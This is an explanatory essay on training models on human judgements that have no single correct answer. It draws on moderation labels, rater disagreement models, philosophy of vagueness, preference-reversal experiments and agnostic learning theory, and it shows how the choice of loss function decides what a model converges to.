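# Learning human decisions that have no single correct function

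## What does it mean for a decision to have no target function?

Engineers train many machine-learning systems on human decisions, such as which posts a moderator took down, which scans a radiologist marked as suspicious, or which of two replies a reader preferred. The usual method is supervised learning, in which a program receives inputs paired with answers and searches for a way to get from one to the other that also works on new inputs. It is clear what the program should learn when every input has a correct answer, but with human decisions, nobody may be able to identify one.

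### Learning from examples

*Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026), defines an example as a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is its label, the answer attached to it. A model is a function f that returns one answer for any input. A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each mistake. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, but the designer of a spam filter might assign 2 to discarding a genuine message and 1 to letting spam through.

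A learning algorithm looks for a function with a low average loss on the training examples. Low loss there is not enough, as a toy case of Cesa-Bianchi's makes plain. Take five possible inputs and two possible labels, which gives 32 ways of labelling the whole set. Three labelled inputs rule out 28 of these and leave four that fit the training data perfectly, and only one of the four is right about the two remaining inputs. Developers therefore keep back part of the labelled data, usually by a random split, and do not train on it. The average loss on these n held-out examples is

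$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_t),\, y_t\big)$$

and it serves as an estimate of the error to expect on new inputs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what the estimate needs: held-out examples that had no influence on the model, that come independently from one fixed distribution, and that are numerous enough.

Cesa-Bianchi assumes in the toy case that one of the 32 labellings is correct. That labelling is the target function, f*, which gives the correct output for every input the model has to handle. A model f approximates f* when its expected loss against f*, E[ℓ(f(X), f*(X))], is small. The held-out score uses the label y in place of f*(x), so the two measures are equivalent only if each label y equals f*(x).

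### Addition, mammograms and insults

Addition of two numbers has a known target function. Anyone can produce as many correct labels as they like and test the model on numbers far longer than any in its training data. A programmer can correct a wrong label without asking for anyone's opinion.

Nobody can write down the function that leads from a mammogram (a breast X-ray) to whether a woman has cancer. There is still a correct answer, and it tends to become known through a biopsy (a tissue sample) or because a tumour shows itself later. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) scored a Google system and the human readers of five British screening services against the same record of which of 115,973 women were found to have cancer within 39 months. The system flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer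 and the first human reader 43.7%, though the system also raised slightly more false alarms. The system could beat the reader because the record did not depend on the reader. If the first reader's decisions had been used as labels, that reader would have scored 100% by definition, and every cancer that the system caught and the reader missed would have counted against the system.

The medical answer key also has flaws. A tumour that doctors find three years later may have been absent from the first scan, and a pathologist has to interpret a biopsy. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, found that pathologists matched the diagnosis of a three-person reference panel in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, although the slides were deliberately chosen to be rather hard. Still, when two pathologists disagree about a slide,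 they are disagreeing about a piece of tissue, and what happens to the patient can be evidence against one of their diagnoses.

Suppose a platform's moderators see one post at a time and choose between "remove" and "keep". The policy is to remove a post if it is insulting enough. A user has answered a stranger's advice with "Whatever you say, boss." Some moderators remove the reply and others keep it. No later test will show who was right, as a biopsy can for a diagnosis. Asking the author what the remark meant, or the stranger whether it hurt, would not settle whether it was insulting *enough*.

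The training data may then contain the same post twice, once with each label. A function returns one answer per input, so no function fits both examples. Dataset builders usually remove the conflict by combining the answers. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes a Reddit comment for which five people chose five different sets of emotions. The published label was "approval", because two of the five had included it. A model can learn to predict such labels, and its held-out score will be a good estimate of how often it predicts them, but the score does not measure whether the comment expressed approval.

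The platform can create a target function by setting a rule. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) considers a guideline under which a comment counts as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed dictionary. Every comment then has exactly one right answer, and a model can approximate the rule much as it would approximate addition. But the rule tests a comment's vocabulary rather than whether it is insulting, and if the dictionary is a poor one, a high score means only that the model agrees closely with a poor dictionary.

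A philosopher might object that there is a fact about whether a post is insulting enough, and that moderators perceive it imperfectly. Moderation would then be like reading mammograms without biopsies to check the readings. That view bears on whether a dissenting moderator is mistaken, but anyone who trains or tests a model would still have only people's judgements to go on.

### Four ways in which a target can be missing

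Moderators differ from one another. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate this with the remark "You're being ridiculous." One rater (a person whose judgements serve as data) finds it offensive, another does not, and each gives the same verdict when the remark comes round again. Chew and colleagues write the answer that rater i holds to be right for item j as

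$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where μ_j is the reading that the population shares and δ_ij is the rater's stable departure from it. If every δ_ij is zero, a single target function remains. If not, there may be as many functions as raters, and the "right" labels depend on who is in the room. When a new rater joined the team in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), for example, exact agreement fell to 39% in that round, against 66% over all rounds. Disagreement does not always mean that standards differ, however. In another of Chew and colleagues' illustrations both raters think sarcasm offensive, and one of them regularly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss." The labels alone look the same in either case: one moderator removes and the other keeps.

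Putting a single moderator in charge might not restore a function, because the same person may remove a post on Monday and keep it on Thursday if they are tired or distracted. Chew and colleagues treat this inconsistency as noise around a settled personal view, which is reasonable when the person has one. How inconsistent people are varies a good deal with the task. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time, and their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were consistent on repeated items but agreed much less with one another. A dataset can therefore have consistency within each rater or agreement between raters without having both.

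The instructions for a decision can also be ambiguous or vague. Guerdan and colleagues call a task ambiguous when it gives too little information to single out one interpretation, and vague when it does not make clear where to draw the line. Their example of ambiguity is the question of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a supporter of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch reader may take it as a slur from the Second World War. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates vagueness with the word "tall", which has one meaning but no particular height at which it begins to apply. The paper also points out that a word can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even when a policy specifies emotional harm,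 some cases are still borderline.

The platform's phrase "insulting enough" is also both ambiguous and vague. It doesn't specify whether the comment must insult the person addressed or any onlooker, an ambiguity that one more sentence of policy could remove. "Enough" is vague, and a longer definition may only move the border cases. People do seem to agree less on questions of degree. When three specialists labelled Brazilian Instagram comments for *HateBR* (2021), their agreement, corrected for chance, was 75% on whether a comment was offensive and 47% on how offensive it was.

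Ambiguity and vagueness can leave a decision without a target function even when there is only one rater, who is careful and perfectly consistent. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) stress in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that such a rater may consider several answers correct. An item is indeterminate when more than one answer is reasonable under the instructions. A moderator who finds both "remove" and "keep" defensible for a post, but can select only one, makes a forced choice. The resulting label is indistinguishable from that of a moderator who had no doubts. Asking moderators for every answer they find reasonable would preserve the difference.

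Finally, the way a question is asked may help form the judgement. A moderator who has never wondered whether "boss" can be a jab forms a view when asked, and that view may depend on whether the screen reads "Is this insulting?", "Would you remove this?" or "Which of these two posts is worse?" A third button marked "both" would let a moderator who already finds both answers reasonable say so, but it would not reveal an earlier opinion if the moderator had none. The clearest recent demonstration of sensitivity to task design used language models, not people, as raters. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets under several task designs. Repeated runs of one model under one design gave similar estimates of how many tweets were offensive, and the estimates varied much more when the design or the model changed. This is a reason for caution about labelling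 formats in general, but weak evidence of how much human judgements would change.

Chew and colleagues' equations have no separate term for the wording of the question. In most datasets everyone answers the same form, so the effect of its wording does not appear as disagreement. The labels can look consistent even when they depend on that wording.

### Decisions and the process behind them

So far, "decision" has meant an output, "remove" or "keep", and not the process that leads to it. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, so different procedures can compute the same function. For example, a child who counts on fingers and a child who carries digits in columns both compute addition.

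Suppose one moderator looks for words on a mental list of slurs, and another imagines being the person addressed. They may always agree on posts full of slurs, but they would probably disagree on "Whatever you say, boss", which contains no slur. If a model matched both of them on a thousand slur-filled posts, that would be no evidence of which moderator's procedure it resembled, if either. Held-out decisions are evidence about a model's process only in cases where the processes being compared would lead to different decisions.

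This matters for one tempting way around the missing target, copying a particular person. Kucharski gives the example of an investment firm that trains a model on one economist's readings of news articles to get that economist's judgement at scale. The firm has specified whose decisions it wants, but not whether it also wants the reasoning that would carry over to an article unlike any the economist has read. The process behind a decision can be definite even when the target is not. For example, the moderator followed some definite process on Monday afternoon, whether or not the post had a right answer.

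### The same problem in AI alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and much of it depends on judgements like the moderator's. To train a chatbot, developers commonly show raters two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which scores any reply, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Like "insulting enough", "better" has no agreed function that defines it. The effects reach further than in the moderator's case, because whatever the reward model learns from its raters also shapes the chatbot's behaviour.

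A judge model is a language model that rates outputs in place of human raters, for instance by marking a chatbot's replies as toxic or harmless. Guerdan and colleagues note that developers usually check a judge model by comparing its ratings with a single "correct" human rating per item, but many items have no single correct rating. Written principles do not remove this difficulty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied the rules that the AI company Anthropic had written for its own models, and the judges disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. Developers can also train a model to imitate its human overseers, using replies that people wrote or their decisions to approve or reject an action. The overseers are then in the same position as the moderator, often with harder cases.

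Each of these systems raises two questions. The first is what the model approximates, which could be a majority's view, one person's habits, or the mix of answers that a particular group gives to a particular wording of the question. The second is how anyone could tell which of these it is, when the held-out labels come from the same people answering the same question as the training labels.

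## Is disagreement a mistake, or a sign that no single answer exists?

Suppose ten moderators judge the post "Whatever you say, boss." Six remove it and four keep it. If one side is mistaken, the platform should find the right answer and train its model on that. If the question has no single right answer, choosing one discards accurate information about how people judge the post. The labels are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires other evidence, such as how the disagreement changes when more people answer or when the same people answer again.

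### Treating disagreement as error

A standard statistical method for handling disagreement comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied records in which several doctors had taken the same patient's history and recorded different answers. They assumed that each patient had a true response, which nobody could observe, and that each doctor recorded it with some error. Their method estimates both the true responses and the doctors' error rates from the recorded answers alone.

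When the model is applied to moderation, each post i has a hidden true label z_i, either "remove" or "keep". A proportion π_k of posts has the true label k. Each moderator j has an error matrix θ_j, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The matrix can capture a bias towards one answer as well as general carelessness. For instance, an over-strict moderator often removes posts that should stay but rarely keeps posts that should be removed.

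If the proportions and the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label:

$$\Pr(z_i = k \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Here y_ij is moderator j's answer on post i. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example whose numbers suit three moderators:

| Moderator | Chance of answering "remove" if the true label is "remove" | Chance of answering "remove" if the true label is "keep" | Answer on this post |
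|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 | remove |
| B | 0.65 | 0.30 | remove |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | keep |

Suppose 20% of posts deserve removal. The weight for "remove" is then 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the weight for "keep" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.11 for "remove" and 0.89 for "keep". The model gives "keep" the higher probability, despite the majority vote, because A and B often remove harmless posts, C rarely misses a bad one, and bad posts are uncommon.

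In practice nobody knows the matrices, so Dawid and Skene estimate them by alternating between two steps. The procedure starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote on each post. It treats these as correct and counts how often each moderator departs from them, which gives initial estimates of the matrices and proportions. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label, as in the example above, and uses the new probabilities to re-estimate the matrices. These two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

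The model assumes that every post has exactly one true label. It also assumes that a moderator's chance of error depends only on that label, so a sly jab is no harder to judge than a plain insult. Given the true label, moderators must err independently of one another, and their error rates must stay the same over time. Enough of them must also do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if too many raters reliably give the wrong answer, the model cannot tell which labels are true.

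The method works well when its assumptions are roughly right. It gives no weight to a rater whose answers are unrelated to the post, and it can still learn from a biased rater by correcting for the bias. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to identify which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, with up to 25 crowd workers labelling each sentence. It gave most sentences a label with high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. So low agreement doesn't prove that no single answer exists.

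However, this certainty depends on each post having a true label, and the procedure does not check that it has one. Suppose a platform has 100 posts: 20 plain insults, 60 harmless remarks and 20 sarcastic jabs. Six of its ten moderators think the jabs are insulting enough to remove, four think they are not, and all ten apply their own standard without error. Starting from the majority vote, the procedure labels the jabs "remove" and estimates that the six make no errors and the other four miss half of the posts that should be removed. It therefore counts a difference in standards as error. It then calculates a probability of 1 that the true label of each jab is "remove". If two of the six changed their minds, it would calculate a probability of 1 that each jab should stay.

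### Right answers that nobody can demonstrate

The four moderators might still be wrong. Legal philosophers have argued for decades over the similar question of whether a judge can be mistaken about what an unclear rule requires.

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words apply clearly to some cases and unclearly to others. The people who write a rule cannot foresee every unclear case, and Hart held that judges have discretion in those cases. A judge should weigh the rule's purpose and the interests at stake, but the decision partly makes new law. Two careful judges could therefore decide differently without either being mistaken.

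Ronald Dworkin rejected this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), arguing that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that the principles still bind a judge when the rules run out. A favourite example was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the New York court refused the claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. For Dworkin, the right answer to a hard case follows from the principles that best fit and justify the statutes and past decisions taken together. Only an imaginary judge with unlimited time and skill, whom Dworkin named Hercules, could be sure of finding it. Disagreement among real judges therefore shows their own limits and leaves open whether the law has an answer.

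This view has some merit. Judges argue as though their opponents had misread the law, and a losing party has a grievance if the court settled the rights in question only after the event. The usual objection is that two sets of principles might fit and justify the record equally well. Dworkin replied that such ties would be rare in a developed legal system, because the principles have so much material to fit. This reply is much weaker for content moderation, where Hercules would have very little to interpret beyond a phrase such as "insulting enough" and many unexplained removals. One can therefore consistently agree with Dworkin about courts and with Hart about moderators.

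The logic of vague words provides another argument for hidden right answers. *Vagueness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes cases that one particular method cannot settle from cases that no possible inquiry could settle. Calculating body mass index may show that a person who looks borderline obese is not a borderline case, but no research will discover the smallest number of grains that makes a heap. The entry also gives a version of the sorites paradox. A one-day-old human being is a child, and anyone who is a child at n days old is still a child at n + 1 days. It follows that a person of 36,500 days, about a hundred years, is a child. This is absurd, so the step from n to n + 1 must fail somewhere, and in classical logic that means there is a last day of childhood.

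Epistemicists, including the philosophers Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, accept this result and hold that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot locate. If they are right, there is a precise degree of insult at which a post becomes insulting enough, and moderators who disagree about a borderline post cannot all be right. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that anyone who holds this view must give reasons to believe the boundaries exist and explain why we cannot find them. Williamson argues that we cannot find them because a word's boundary depends on how everybody uses it, in a way too intricate to trace, and a slight change in usage would move it. On his account, someone who named the exact boundary would be right only by luck and so would not know where it was.

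A later chapter with the same title, *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argues that this explains too little. People don't know what to say about a whole range of borderline cases, and some expressions, such as "roughly six feet tall", are vague on purpose. The chapter defines a clear case as one where, if two people give conflicting verdicts, at least one of them must have fallen short in some way. In a borderline case, both verdicts can be faultless. This definition is useful to anyone who collects labels, because they can apply it by examining the raters' conduct, without locating a boundary.

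An epistemicist and a follower of Hart both predict that careful people will split over borderline posts, so more ratings will never show which of them is right. We can still test whether the disagreement comes from carelessness, because random slips should average out over many raters and become rarer when people take more care or look again.

### More raters and more context

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement averages out. They drew 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers assumed the first sentence was true and rated how likely the second was to be true as well, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs, with an average of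 39 ratings each.

If every pair has one true position on the slider and raters miss it by accident, the ratings should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. If raters interpret the sentences differently, the ratings may form several clusters. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings. They fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture of as many curves as needed, and compared how well each predicted the ten. Most pairs needed only one curve, but about 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the mixture used extra clusters, it generally predicted the held-out ratings better. In one of the split pairs, the rating depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

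Random slips are a poor explanation for a second cluster that reappears among other raters, but systematic mistakes could still produce one. For example, a third of the raters might overlook the same word or understand the instructions differently. Each rater saw a pair only once, so the study cannot show whether raters would stay in the same cluster if they rated it again. Even when all the raters form a single cluster, that doesn't prove their agreement reflects a fact, since they may share a convention or a misconception.

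Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They were testing whether raters disagree because isolated sentences leave out too much and each reader fills the gaps differently. They took 300 pairs of related words and collected judgements on the words alone, on sentences containing them, and on a sentence preceded by a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are also more tiring, which could spread the ratings by itself, but fatigue should not sort them into clusters. The gain from allowing extra clusters rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, then stayed level at 0.22 for paragraphs. So the step from words to sentences probably did give people more to disagree about, while some of the further spread with paragraphs may be due to fatigue. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski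 suggest that people fall back on a conventional reading of a bare word, but guess at what the writer meant when they have context.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no single answer. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) surveys many labelling projects, including one in which people identified what pronouns and other expressions refer to. Raters disagreed on 64.3% of the items in that collection, but ambiguity accounted for only 12.6% of those disagreements. In another widely used collection, ambiguity accounted for 31%. Most of the other disagreements could be ordinary misreadings. The survey also describes a project on parts of speech, where some disagreements were plain errors and others concerned debatable cases, such as whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. The debatable cases remained even as the guidelines became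 more detailed. Disagreement that persists in this way is better evidence that no single answer exists than the amount of disagreement is, although a new guideline can also remove a disagreement by inventing an answer.

A trained model's uncertainty does not reliably identify the indeterminate items, so it can't replace the answers of 50 paid raters. A model can be uncertain about an item on which people are unanimous and confident about one that divides them. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the probabilities from BERT, a language model that they had trained on single labels, with their own raters' answers. Even on pairs where the model chose the majority answer, the mismatch between its probabilities and the human split, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.37, compared with the 0.03 that sampling variation alone would have produced. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident,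 and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, examined 29 models and found that an item's difficulty for the models is only loosely related to how much people disagree about it.

### The same person, asked again

When raters split into clusters, each rater may still have a firm view. Asking the same person more than once tests this, and the results depend a good deal on whether the question stays the same.

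In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to evaluate pairs of imaginary bets in two ways. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The bigger bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept to sell each one.

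A person who prefers the safer bet should presumably ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students later put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize every time they had chosen the safer one. They had rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not their choices and prices agreed, so indifference does not explain the result. Carelessness does not explain it well either, because careless mistakes should go in both directions, and 144 students never chose the bet with the larger prize and then put a higher price on the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

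They also ran a version with 14 students who played for real money. Each student made every choice and set every price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. When students chose the safer bet, they still priced the bigger one higher 56% of the time, but when they chose the bigger bet, they priced the safer one higher 11% of the time. The chance to reconsider should have removed most careless answers, yet a large asymmetry remained.

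The two sets of answers don't show that pricing is the faulty method and choosing the sound one. An economist might still argue that the students had true preferences and that pricing distorts them, and that may be so. *Moral Preference Reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can also reverse completely when the question is asked in a different way, including when the same people do both tasks. It concludes that people sometimes construct these judgements on the spot.

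The kidney studies kept the question the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order. In the larger of the two experiments, 52 participants gave enough answers to analyse.

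When one patient was the obvious choice, people chose the same patient more than 99% of the time. On three pairs that divided the participants, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The participants split 53% to 47% on this pair, and individuals also changed their minds about it. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

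General inattention cannot explain this pattern, because inattentive people would have answered the easy pairs inconsistently too. Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual answer on a divisive pair. On the pair just described, they took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 when they gave their usual answer. After each choice a window asked them to confirm, and they went back to change their answer in fewer than 2% of cases. Boerstler and colleagues used all of each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature. People answered less consistently when the two patients scored nearly the same under those weights.

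This rules out a good deal of carelessness, but it does not show that no correct answer existed. Someone who compares two parcels by hand will also hesitate and contradict themselves when the weights are close, even though one is heavier. A participant might have a settled view of which patient matters more but perceive it imperfectly each time. Or the participant might consider both patients equally deserving. The study required a choice, so an undecided participant had to pick someone each time, and the resulting changes would look the same as those from a settled view imperfectly perceived.

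Boerstler and colleagues also asked whether people's underlying priorities changed between sessions. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often two models would pick the same patient. Models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. However, models fitted to an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, so roughly half of the apparent change within one person may come from fitting each model to just 60 answers.

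Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Many came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have been taking shortcuts because they were tired, or they may have learned what mattered to them by considering many cases. A developer would want to discard the later answers if participants were tired, and the earlier ones if they were learning. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which it was from choices alone, and would need to ask people for their reasons. Some participants may also have been hasty, since among those who often changed their answers, the ones whose priorities also seemed to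 shift responded faster than the ones whose priorities held steady.

Whatever its cause, this kind of instability lowers the human ceiling, the highest score a model can be expected to reach given how much people disagree with one another and with themselves. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

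Even experts can be inconsistent in their own judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists who scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point, more often up than down. Lin and colleagues do not report how many scores they compared, but it may be very few, since all their percentages are multiples of one-eighth. A one-point move could be a slip, a change of standard or a borderline case, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

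The experts also described their criteria in writing. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate each expert, with and without the written criteria. Adding the criteria improved accuracy for one expert, made no difference for another and reduced it for seven. Expert judgement may be partly tacit, so that written criteria leave out much of what the expert does. But the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, and they may have described a tidier method than the one they used. The language model may also have made poor use of the criteria. Its predictions matched the experts' innovativeness scores only 4% of the time, which suggests that it did not learn how they used the scale. A model's failure to imitate an expert is therefore weak evidence that the expert had no definite standard.

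### Constructed labels and the facts behind them

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* that "ground truth", the labels developers treat as correct, is always the product of choices about sources, categories and labellers. In one of their examples, a model trained to sort images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy. When researchers merged the types into five, a new model reached 92% on the same images. Which set of labels is right depends on what the classification is for.

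The argument is persuasive about labels, and it applies even to sensor readings, which people tend to assume involve no judgement. But some labels still have a fact behind them. Högberg and colleagues also discuss a well-known mushroom dataset whose creator took the classifications from a field guide and put every species of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class. That was a human decision, and later users of the dataset cannot tell which species it affected. Yet each of those mushrooms is either poisonous or not, and a toxicologist could find out. A platform that files every disputed jab under "remove" has made the same kind of decision, but has no such test to check it against. If it keeps only the final label, it also loses the record of which posts its moderators disagreed about.

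## What does a model converge to when people give different answers?

Suppose again that six of ten moderators remove the post "Whatever you say, boss" and four keep it. Even if nobody ever establishes which side is right, a model's prediction of the proportion who remove it can still be accurate or inaccurate.

So there may be a target after all, even here. The developer has to fix the kind of posts the model will handle, the group of people whose judgement counts, and the exact question they answer. Each post then has a target distribution, meaning the proportions in which that group would give each answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which deals with choices between two replies, defines the proportion as an average over raters:

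$$p^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim p(h)}\big[p_h(x)\big]$$

For moderation, h is a moderator drawn at random from the group, and p_h(x) is the probability that this moderator removes post x. The probability is 0 or 1 if the moderator would always make the same decision about x, and between 0 and 1 if the decision would vary. The average of p_h(x) over moderators exists even when they disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent.

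### Learning proportions from single answers

Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, studied how a program can learn proportions of this kind. An ordinary concept either applies to an input or does not, whereas their probabilistic concept, or p-concept, is a function c that gives each input's probability of receiving a positive label. (They use "target distribution" to mean something else, how often each input occurs.) One of their examples is college admission, where some applicants get in whichever officer reads their file, while for others it depends on the officer. Another is the word "chair", which people agree on except in cases like stools and benches. Dawid and Skene treated disagreement as error, but Kearns and Schapire model it as part of what the program should learn.

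The program sees only whether each application was accepted or rejected, not c(x). The same application rarely appears twice, so the program can't estimate c(x) by counting how often that application is accepted. It has to rely on some regularity in c. With "tall", for instance, the share of people who apply the word to someone should never fall as that person's height increases. Suppose several thousand people of different heights each get one yes-or-no verdict from a random rater. Kearns and Schapire's algorithm sorts the people by height, divides them into equal-sized groups that each span a narrow range of heights, and predicts for each group the share of "tall" verdicts it contains. The prediction may be poor in a group where the true share rises steeply with height. But the share can rise by at most 1 in total, so there can be few such groups. With enough examples, the estimate will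 very probably lie within any chosen margin of c(x) for all but a small fraction of people.

Kearns and Schapire distinguish estimating the proportion from the easier goal of predicting the likelier label. For "Whatever you say, boss", the easier goal only requires the output "remove", which matches a random moderator six times in ten, the most any fixed answer can achieve. The harder goal requires the output 0.6. Rounding a good estimate of the proportion gives a good prediction of the label, but you can't tell from "remove" alone whether six in ten moderators would remove the post or all of them would.

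### Learning without assuming a true function

The algorithm for "tall" works because the developer knows something about the shape of c. Nobody can promise anything so simple about insults. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, therefore asked what a learning algorithm can achieve when its designer assumes almost nothing about where the labels come from. They could not require the model to come close to the target, since nearness to it "may be impossible or undefined". Instead they compare the model with a "touchstone" class T, a set of functions that the designer picks as the standard. An algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a function h whose expected loss is within ε of the best in that class:

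$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(h(X), Y)\big] \;\le\; \min_{t \in T}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(t(X), Y)\big] + \varepsilon$$

Here Y is the label observed with the input X. The guarantee makes sense whether the labels come from a rule, a group of people who disagree, or a coin flip.

For example, let T contain every rule that adds up a weight for each word in a post and removes the post if the total is high enough. Suppose the best of these rules disagrees with a randomly chosen moderator's decision 30% of the time. With an ε of 0.01, an algorithm succeeds if it finds a rule that disagrees 31% of the time. Part of the 30% may come from moderators disagreeing with one another, and the rest from word weights being a crude way to detect an insult. The guarantee does not separate the two. Kearns and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm achieves this guarantee even for some very simple classes, such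 as rules that join conditions with "and".

In agnostic learning, a model with enough data and successful training approaches the lowest expected loss that its class of functions allows. When people give different answers, what the model learns therefore depends on the loss.

### Which loss yields which summary

Suppose ten raters score one post for insult on a scale from 0 to 10, and their scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 10. A model has to output a single number. Three candidates are the mode (0), the median (2) and the mean (3.6), and their average losses over the ten raters are as follows.

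| Output | Squared error | Absolute error | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mode) | 29.80 | 3.60 | **0.60** |
| 2 (the median) | 19.40 | **3.20** | 0.80 |
| 3.6 (the mean) | **16.84** | 3.64 | 1.00 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean, because that is where the raters' differences above and below the output cancel out. Absolute error behaves differently. If the output moves up slightly, it gets further from every rater below it and closer to every rater above it by the same amount, so the best place is where equal numbers lie on each side. For these scores that is 2. Zero-one loss counts only exact matches, and the most common score is 0. (On a continuous scale exact matches may never occur, so the loss has to allow a margin, and it then leads to the middle of the most crowded stretch.)

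No rater gave the post a 3.6, or any score between 3 and 9. But a platform that removes posts scoring 3 or more will remove this one if its model was trained with squared error, and keep it if the model was trained with either of the other losses.

The loss can also make a model choose the minority's answer. Of the ten moderators, six removed "Whatever you say, boss" and four kept it. If the loss is 2 for removing a post that a moderator kept and 1 for keeping a post that a moderator removed, then removing this post has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and keeping it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A model that minimises the expected loss therefore keeps the post.

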